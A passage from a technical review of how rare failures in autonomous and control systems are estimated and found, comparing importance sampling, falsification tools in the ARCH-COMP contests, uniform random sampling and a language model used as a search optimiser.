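The figure of 510,000 agrees with theory. To reach this accuracy, random sampling needs enough runs to produce nearly five failures on average, which is about 520,000 runs at one fall per 110,000.

These reductions are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions in the search for a first failure. A search can concentrate on the few starts with the highest predicted risk, but an estimate must also cover the less dangerous ones, which are so numerous that they may contribute a large share of all failures.

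A team that has trained several versions of a controller also has to choose one. Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, taken from different points in training. After 500,000 random runs, 36 of them had never fallen, so the tester could only pick one of the 36 at random. With importance sampling, the tester soon saw the weaker versions fall and chose one that was more than three times as reliable as the random pick.

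Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version of the humanoid's controller wasn't the safest. Falls are so rare in random training runs that late training does little to make them rarer. Checking how the versions ranked for safety took 160,000 random runs for each version, or 231 days on a single processor core, and two versions never fell in those runs.

### How a missed type of failure hides

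An estimate can be correct on average and still be too low most of the time. In the example with 10,000 poses, suppose another 1% of poses are as dangerous as the hard ones but the predictor rates them as easy. The true failure probability is then 0.0002. Only about 50 of the 10,000 runs start from the overlooked poses, and in 60% of tests none of these runs ends in a fall, so the tester reports 0.0001, half the true value. In most other tests, one or two of these runs end in a fall, and each fall has a weight of 1.98, which makes the estimate too high.

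*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an error can be undetectable from the results. In the paper's example, the disturbance X has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X is very high or very low. The tester knows only about the failures at high values and samples around those values.

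Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3, and the tester draws 10,000 values from a normal distribution centred on 4. The estimate is close to 0.00003, with a standard error of about 2%. The true value is 0.0014, more than 40 times as high. Most failures occur below −3, but this distribution produces a value that low only about once in a trillion draws. Such a value would have a weight in the hundreds of millions, so the estimate is still correct on average, but no tester would ever run enough draws for that to help.

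Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested estimation methods on a pendulum that can fall left or right, with a true failure probability of about one in 51,000. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by 54%. Its estimates had a spread of just 5 percentage points across ten trials, so repeating the test would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer. Random sampling was off by 81% on average, but its estimates varied so much between trials that they would have been clearly unreliable.

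Delecki and colleagues avoided the error by letting the distribution of each push depend on the pendulum's current state. Their algorithm learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning, which covers both kinds of fall. The average estimate was 4% too low. The method also worked on a model of an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, with six disturbances at each of 200 steps. It overestimated the risk there by 6% on average, which was closer than any of the three baselines.

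Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimator covers all types of failure, because missing one would have made its results vary widely. The pendulum example shows that low variation doesn't prove this. Their estimates also agreed with the results of 20 million random runs, which is better evidence, but a tester who could do that many runs wouldn't need importance sampling.

### Random sampling as a safeguard

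Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling in parallel with the guided method. If the random runs produce several failures, the tester uses their failure rate. Otherwise, the tester uses the guided estimate. At worst this takes twice as many runs as random sampling alone. In the example with the two limits, 10,000 random draws would contain about 14 failures, which would expose the error.

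Testers can still miss rarer types of failure. If a tester adds 15,000 random runs to the 15,000 guided ones for the humanoid and sees no fall in the random runs, the 3/N rule excludes only failure rates above one in 5,000. The guided estimate would be about one in 110,000. A type of fall that the guided runs neglect could make the true rate 20 times as high, and the guided and random runs could both miss it.

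Uesato and colleagues also expect the predictor to give some protection, because it learned from weaker controllers and so tends to overestimate risk. This helps only if it overestimates the risk of the neglected starts more than that of the others, since a factor common to all starts cancels out. The humanoid predictor gives higher outputs for unfamiliar poses, which is a better safeguard, but this doesn't help with familiar poses that are difficult only for the finished controller.

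Mixing random runs into the guided test gives a firmer guarantee. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of the starting states from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. This caps the weight of any failure at 1/(1−α), which is 2 for an even split. They use the cap to derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence, even if the predicted region misses some failures.

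For a quadrotor with a conventional controller, a million runs with the guided method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from random sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. However, the guided method needs many runs to certify that failures are very rare. At 95% confidence, its bound after N runs is never below about 8.6/N, even if no run fails. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in 110,000 would therefore take at least 950,000 runs, nearly three times as many as random sampling would need if no run failed. Guided runs can't replace runs from the ordinary distribution, because only the latter test the starting conditions that the predictor rates as safe.

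Arief and colleagues get an upper bound on the failure probability with fewer runs by assuming that any condition more extreme than one that causes failure also causes failure. A classifier can then learn a region that is sure to contain all failures, and the tester estimates the probability of that region, which is at least as high as the failure probability. The assumption is plausible for a car with too little room to brake, but doubtful for a walking robot, because a harder push may restore its balance.

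Other recent methods try to find every type of failure before estimating how often failures happen. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, separate the search for failure regions from the fitting of the sampling distribution. They restrict the final distribution so that the estimate has a finite variance, but add that this doesn't guarantee stable results with a limited number of runs. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. Its method chooses the number of components in the sampling distribution automatically and gives extreme values more weight.

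Long runs are also harder to sample because they have many disturbance variables. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) relies on the observation that a system usually has far fewer types of failure than disturbance variables, so it fits each component of the sampling distribution along only a few directions. Its tests include aircraft ground collision avoidance.

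### A four-legged robot and a robot arm in 2026

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a failure predictor both to train and to test learned controllers. They train the predictor on runs of the controller they are improving, not on weaker versions, and collect new runs after each update. They therefore don't have to assume that weak and strong controllers fail alike, but the predictor has fewer failures to learn from after each improvement. Like Dietrich and colleagues, they always draw some conditions without regard to predicted risk.

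The simulated four-legged robot, a Go2, walks over terrain that the tester can change at every step. The original controller failed at a rate of 3.58 in 10,000. Within three rounds, further training on terrain chosen with the predictor lowered this rate to 2.48, while training on random terrain lowered it only to 3.57. The gap isn't due to the choice of terrain alone, because the two methods also used different training settings and amounts of data. After six rounds, and with a better threshold for switching between the original and retrained controllers, the rate was 1.47.

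He and colleagues estimated these rates by importance sampling. Because the terrain changes during the run, a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps, and this product can become very large.

They also applied the method to a real robot arm that picks up a banana and puts it down elsewhere. In 50 trials, the weighted failure rate was 3.72% for the arm trained with the predictor's help and 8.53% for one trained on random examples. Both used the same switching method. They call these estimates imprecise. The weights were so unequal that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only about 12.

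## Benchmark contests: search against uniform random sampling

In each case so far, a single research group chose the system, the search method and the random baseline. Public contests give a broader view because several teams run their tools on the same systems, and the organisers report results for uniform random sampling alongside theirs. Random sampling does about as well as the best tools on some requirements, but on others it finds no violations in 15,000 simulations.

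### Scoring a run

Contest teams write each requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. A program gives every run a robustness value, which is the margin by which the run meets the requirement, or a negative number if the run violates it. A falsification tool searches for inputs that push this value below zero. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) compares robustness to the radius of a tube around the recorded signal. Every signal inside the tube would meet the requirement.

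Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the example of a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. Its speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, which in STL is

G[0,20](speed ≤ 120).

G stands for "always". The robustness is the smallest value of 120 − speed during those 20 seconds, or 120 minus the highest speed.

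The car starts at rest. The search sets seven throttle positions between 0 and 100 and three brake positions between 0 and 325, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator joins them into smooth curves. Without braking, full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards takes the car to a speed of 119.6 within the 20-second window, giving a robustness of +0.42. The car passes 120 just after the window ends. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2 within the window, a violation with a robustness of −0.21.

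In longer requirements, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window and "eventually" the largest, while "not" reverses the sign.

Under these rules, a search can make progress without changing the score. One gearbox requirement states that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B". If the engine reaches 3,400 rpm, "not A" scores +400. The speed part can never score more than +35, so the whole requirement scores +400 however fast the car goes. The car's speed can affect the score only once the engine speed is almost low enough. For requirements about gears, small changes to the input make no difference to the score because the gear number takes only four values.

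### The contest and its results

ARCH-COMP, the yearly comparison of verification tools, has a category for falsification. According to *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), each tool attempts each requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The teams report how many attempts found a violation, and the mean and median number of simulations in those attempts. They also submit the violating inputs so an organiser can check them.

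The mean leaves out failed attempts, which can make a method look much better than it is. On one gear requirement, only one of ten attempts with random sampling found a violation, after 923 simulations. The other nine used 1,500 each, so random sampling took about 14,400 simulations to find one violation.

The table shows the mean number of simulations in successful attempts, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compiled from the 2025 contest. Brackets show the number of successful attempts if it was below ten. The last column shows their own method, which was limited to 100 simulations per attempt.

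| Requirement | Best contest tool | Uniform random | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car with automatic gearbox** | | | |
| Speed at most 120 for 20 s | 4.8 | none | 1.0 |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 2.1 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Stays in gear 1 for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 8.7 | 923 (1) | none |
| Same for gear 2 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Same for gear 3 | 1.1 | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| Same for gear 4 | 2.4 | 932 (3) | none |
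| If engine below 3,000 rpm, speed below 35 for 4 s | 7.4 | 74.4 | 3.3 |
| Same, speed below 50 for 8 s | 6.2 | 251 | 4.7 |
| Same, speed below 65 for 20 s | 5.9 | 185 | 4.8 |
| All three speed limits together | 6.4 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| **Magnet with neural controller** | | | |
| Settles after each change of target | 2.0 | 38.6 | 97 (1) |
| Same, with a wider tolerance | 30.9 | not tested | none |
| Prescribed response to a nearly constant target | 192 | not tested | 1.0 |
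| **Five cars in a line** | | | |
| Gap between cars 4 and 5 at most 40 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| That gap reaches 15 within any 30 s | 3.0 | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| Gap 1–2 stays small or gap 4–5 grows large | 5.7 | 77.9 | 1.7 |
| Gap 4–5 at least 8 for 5 s within any 30 s | 177 | none | 58.6 (5) |
| Gap 4–5 stays wide after gap 1–2 was wide | 31.4 | 28.5 | 17.1 |
| All gaps above 7.5 for 50 s | 111 | 338 (7) | 9.0 |
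| **F-16 ground collision avoidance** | | | |
| Stays above the ground | 1.0 | not tested | 1.0 |
| **Steam condenser with neural controller** | | | |
| Pressure within limits at the end | 45.1 | not tested | none |

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues enter zero successes for random sampling in the four rows marked "not tested". But Khandait and colleagues state that nobody ran random sampling on those requirements, so the zeros represent missing data.

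Random sampling does well when a large share of the permitted inputs cause a violation. About one random run in eight takes the engine past 4,750 rpm. On one requirement for the five cars, random sampling needed an average of 28.5 runs to find a violation, fewer than any contest tool, and the next best needed 31.4. That lead means little, because the number of random runs until the first violation has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. An average over ten attempts has a standard error of about a third of the mean, or 9 runs here.

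Uniform random sampling rarely finds a violation of the speed limit because only extreme inputs cause one. Even full throttle exceeds the limit by just 0.2, so the first four throttle values must all be close to 100 and the first two brake values close to 0. Later values don't matter because they don't affect the first 20 seconds. If each of the six values had to lie within 5% of the end of its range, a uniform draw would succeed once in 64 million runs. A random test that used only the two ends of each range would succeed about once in 64 runs.

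A search can fail even when it is guided in the right direction. ATheNA, one of the contest tools, used a manually written guide that rewarded high throttle and low braking, but its search found no violation of the speed limit in ten attempts.

FReaK was the best contest tool on 20 of the 21 requirements. It fits a linear model to the simulations so far, using extra variables to capture the nonlinear behaviour. It then computes the input with the lowest robustness on that model, tries it in the real simulator and refits the model. The worst input for a linear model tends to lie at the limits of the allowed input range, as with the sign rule, and this probably helps with requirements like the speed limit.

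### The two neural controllers

In the magnet benchmark, a neural network holds a magnet in the air at a target position, and the search chooses how the target moves over 40 seconds. When the magnet is off target by more than a small tolerance, it must return within two seconds and then stay within the tolerance for one second. At a target of 2, the tolerance is 0.065.

Random sampling found a violation in every attempt, after 38.6 simulations on average. Of the five tools in the main results, only FReaK was faster. ForeSee needed 115 simulations, ATheNA 322 and Ψ-TaLiRo 367, while ARIsTEO succeeded in only four of its ten attempts.

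This ranking depends on the shape of the input. In the results above, each team could choose how to build its target signal. Another version of the contest uses the same network and requirement but fixes the target to three constant levels. In that version, random sampling came last with 277 simulations, while FReaK needed 37 and the other four needed between 58 and 115.

Widening the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085 at a target of 2 makes violations much harder to find. FReaK's average rose from 2 simulations to 31, and three of the five tools found no violation.

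The steam condenser has a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier measurements. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. The search can vary the input only between 3.99 and 4.01, a range of half a percent. FReaK found a violation in every attempt, after 45 simulations on average. None of the other tools that tried found one, although they had up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

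FReaK did not take part the following year. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list no violation for the condenser by any tool, so a reader of those results alone would not know that failures exist. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) had also found failures of a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, by combining a local search with either uniform random sampling or simulated annealing as the global method. Random sampling can thus be useful as part of a search even where it would do poorly alone.

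### A language model as the search algorithm

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the numerical optimiser with GPT-5 mini, a small language model. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of the last ten runs. For each run, it lists the robustness, some of the recorded output values and the moment that determined the robustness. The model returns one new set of input values, the simulator runs with them, and the process repeats until a run violates the requirement.

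The model ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six of them, it found a violation on the first simulation in all ten attempts.

Unlike a numerical optimiser, which has no information before its first run, the language model has learned from text that throttle makes a car faster and braking slows it down. The researchers couldn't read GPT-5 mini's full reasoning, but a smaller open model wrote that it needed high throttle and low brake, then set every throttle value to 100 and every brake value to 0.

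They also tested how much the names matter, using the smaller GPT-5 nano. With numbered inputs and only the robustness as feedback, the model took 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt included the names and the requirement, it took 1.4 on average and never failed.

The names don't explain all the first-run successes. GPT-5 nano also violated the third magnet requirement on its first run when the inputs had no names. The target there can vary only between 1.95 and 2.05, so a simple guess, such as holding it at its highest value, may be enough. Names can also mislead the model. On the cars requirement where random sampling beat the contest tools, GPT-5 nano succeeded in all ten attempts without names but in only five when given the names and the requirement. Memory may also explain some successes, since these benchmarks have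 been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

The language model succeeded in only one of ten attempts on the first magnet requirement. The cap of 100 simulations doesn't explain this, because random sampling, at its measured rate, would succeed in about nine of ten attempts under the same cap.

Fewer simulations don't always mean less time. On the gearbox benchmark, each step with GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds. For the first of the combined engine and speed requirements, it needed 3.3 steps, or about 270 seconds, while random sampling needed 74 simulations. The language model therefore saves time only if each simulation takes at least 3.6 seconds.

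A different tool based on a language model, GLLMPro, entered the 2026 contest with GPT-5, the fixed input format and the full 1,500 simulations. It made the car exceed its speed limit on the first simulation of every attempt, while random sampling never did. It also found a violation of the magnet requirement with the wider tolerance in all ten attempts, after 170 simulations on average. But it needed more simulations than random sampling on several other requirements, including the first and fourth gear requirements, where it took 36 and 161 simulations and random sampling took 20.5 and 48.

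### Measuring difficulty with random runs

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, measure how hard a requirement is to violate by the percentage q of random runs that violate it. They usually estimate q from 2,000 simulations. With p = q/100, the chance that the first violation comes at run k is (1 − p)^(k−1)·p, and the mean of k is

1/p = 100/q.

A requirement with q = 5% takes 20 random runs on average to violate. For a 95% chance of at least one violation, a tester needs about 300/q runs, with q in percent, by the same arithmetic as the 3/N rule.

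Kundu and colleagues measured q = 9.05% for the first gear requirement, so uniform random sampling needs 11 runs on average to find a violation. For their hardest navigation requirement, q was 0.003%, or about 33,000 runs. Their tool, FlexiFal, found a violation of that navigation requirement in all ten attempts, taking 148 seconds on average. It runs simulations with random inputs and fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input values that predicts the robustness. It then draws new random inputs from the part of the input space where the tree predicts the lowest robustness.

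In a cruise control benchmark, the measured q was zero, but FlexiFal found a violation in every attempt within about 1.5 seconds.

Estimates of q from a fitted model can also be wrong. In the 2025 contest, the tool Part-X calculated 95% confidence bounds on the share of inputs that violate each requirement. For the second gear requirement in the fixed format, both bounds were zero. Yet random sampling found a violation of this requirement about once in 74 runs, and Part-X found one in every attempt. Khandait and colleagues published the bounds without analysing them in depth.

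### What a fair comparison needs

Comparisons should count every simulation, including those used for training. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that one tool in the 2019 contest needed a single simulation on some benchmarks, but only after training. Training can also take up most of the time. For one requirement on a two-tank system, Kundu and colleagues report 2.0 seconds for a search that uses a neural network model of the plant and 7.1 seconds for the decision tree. The 7.1 seconds include training, but the 2.0 seconds leave out 4.3 hours of it because the same network can be reused for many requirements. If the network saves about 5 seconds per requirement, it would take about 3,000 requirements to recover the training time. The humanoid search also lost much of its apparent speed-up once training was counted.

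Unequal budgets can distort a ranking in either direction. On the requirement that the gap between cars 4 and 5 regularly stays at 8 or more, the language model ranked third because only five of its ten attempts succeeded, but each attempt stopped after 100 simulations. Counting the failed attempts, it used 159 simulations per violation, fewer than FReaK's 177. Ψ-TaLiRo's main algorithm shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all ten gearbox requirements, while other tools had 1,500 for each.

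For a fair comparison, both methods must also choose from the same disturbances. Random sampling violated the first gear requirement about once in 14,400 runs with smooth pedal curves, but once in 20 with the fixed format, where the pedals jump to a new level every five seconds. This 700-fold difference, for the same car and requirement, is far larger than most differences between search tools. In the part of the contest with free input formats, FlexiFal's results were copies of its fixed-format ones, so comparing them with other tools' results is risky.

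The random baseline should include disturbances that last. The contest does this well because its random inputs hold a level for several seconds or change gradually. If the throttle changed at random every hundredth of a second, the changes would mostly cancel, as they do in the slow linear loop. The gear results show that how long a disturbance should last depends on the system, so a tester should try several durations. The tester can also add runs that use only the ends of each range, which take little extra computation.

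Ten attempts are also too few to reliably detect small differences in success rate. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives 95% confidence intervals for success rates over ten attempts, and some of these intervals run from 42% to 93%. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) leaves out every benchmark whose requirement random sampling violates within 75 simulations in more than half of attempts, which corresponds to a q above about 0.9%. Leaving them out is sensible for comparing search tools with each other, but averages over the remaining benchmarks exaggerate the advantage of search over random sampling.

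### Equal budgets in a system without feedback

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, compared search and random sampling with equal budgets. They simulated neural networks that do part of their computation with light. These are not control systems, and no effects build up over time through feedback. Each device has 32 small manufacturing and alignment errors, such as the tilt of a lens, each within a tolerance. The tester chooses the 32 values and measures how wrong the network's predictions become.

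Across 120 trained models, the search always found a device with a larger prediction error than the worst of 1,000 random devices. The error was 1.06 to 2.71 times as large, with a median of 1.63. The search used about 16,000 evaluations, so part of this difference could have come from the extra evaluations. Roy and colleagues therefore gave uniform sampling the same number of evaluations on 24 of the models, and the search still found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as large.

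These ratios are smaller than the factor of six for the balancing pole, partly because they include the error that the networks make even on a perfect (nominal) device. On a heat exchanger task, one group of models had an average error of 0.35% on the nominal device, 0.44% on the worst of 200 random devices and 1.18% on the device that the search found. The increase over the nominal error was more than nine times as large for the search as for random sampling.

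Random devices with each error set to one end of its tolerance range were a stronger baseline than devices with errors drawn uniformly from that range. Given the same budget as the search, they came within 10% of its result on 8 of the 24 models. The gap also narrowed when all four layers of the network shared the same eight errors instead of having independent ones. The search's worst case was then only 1.07 to 1.44 times as large as the worst of 200 random devices. Shared errors probably cancel less than independent ones, just as lasting disturbances cancel less than brief ones in a slow control loop, but sharing them also gives the search fewer devices to choose from.
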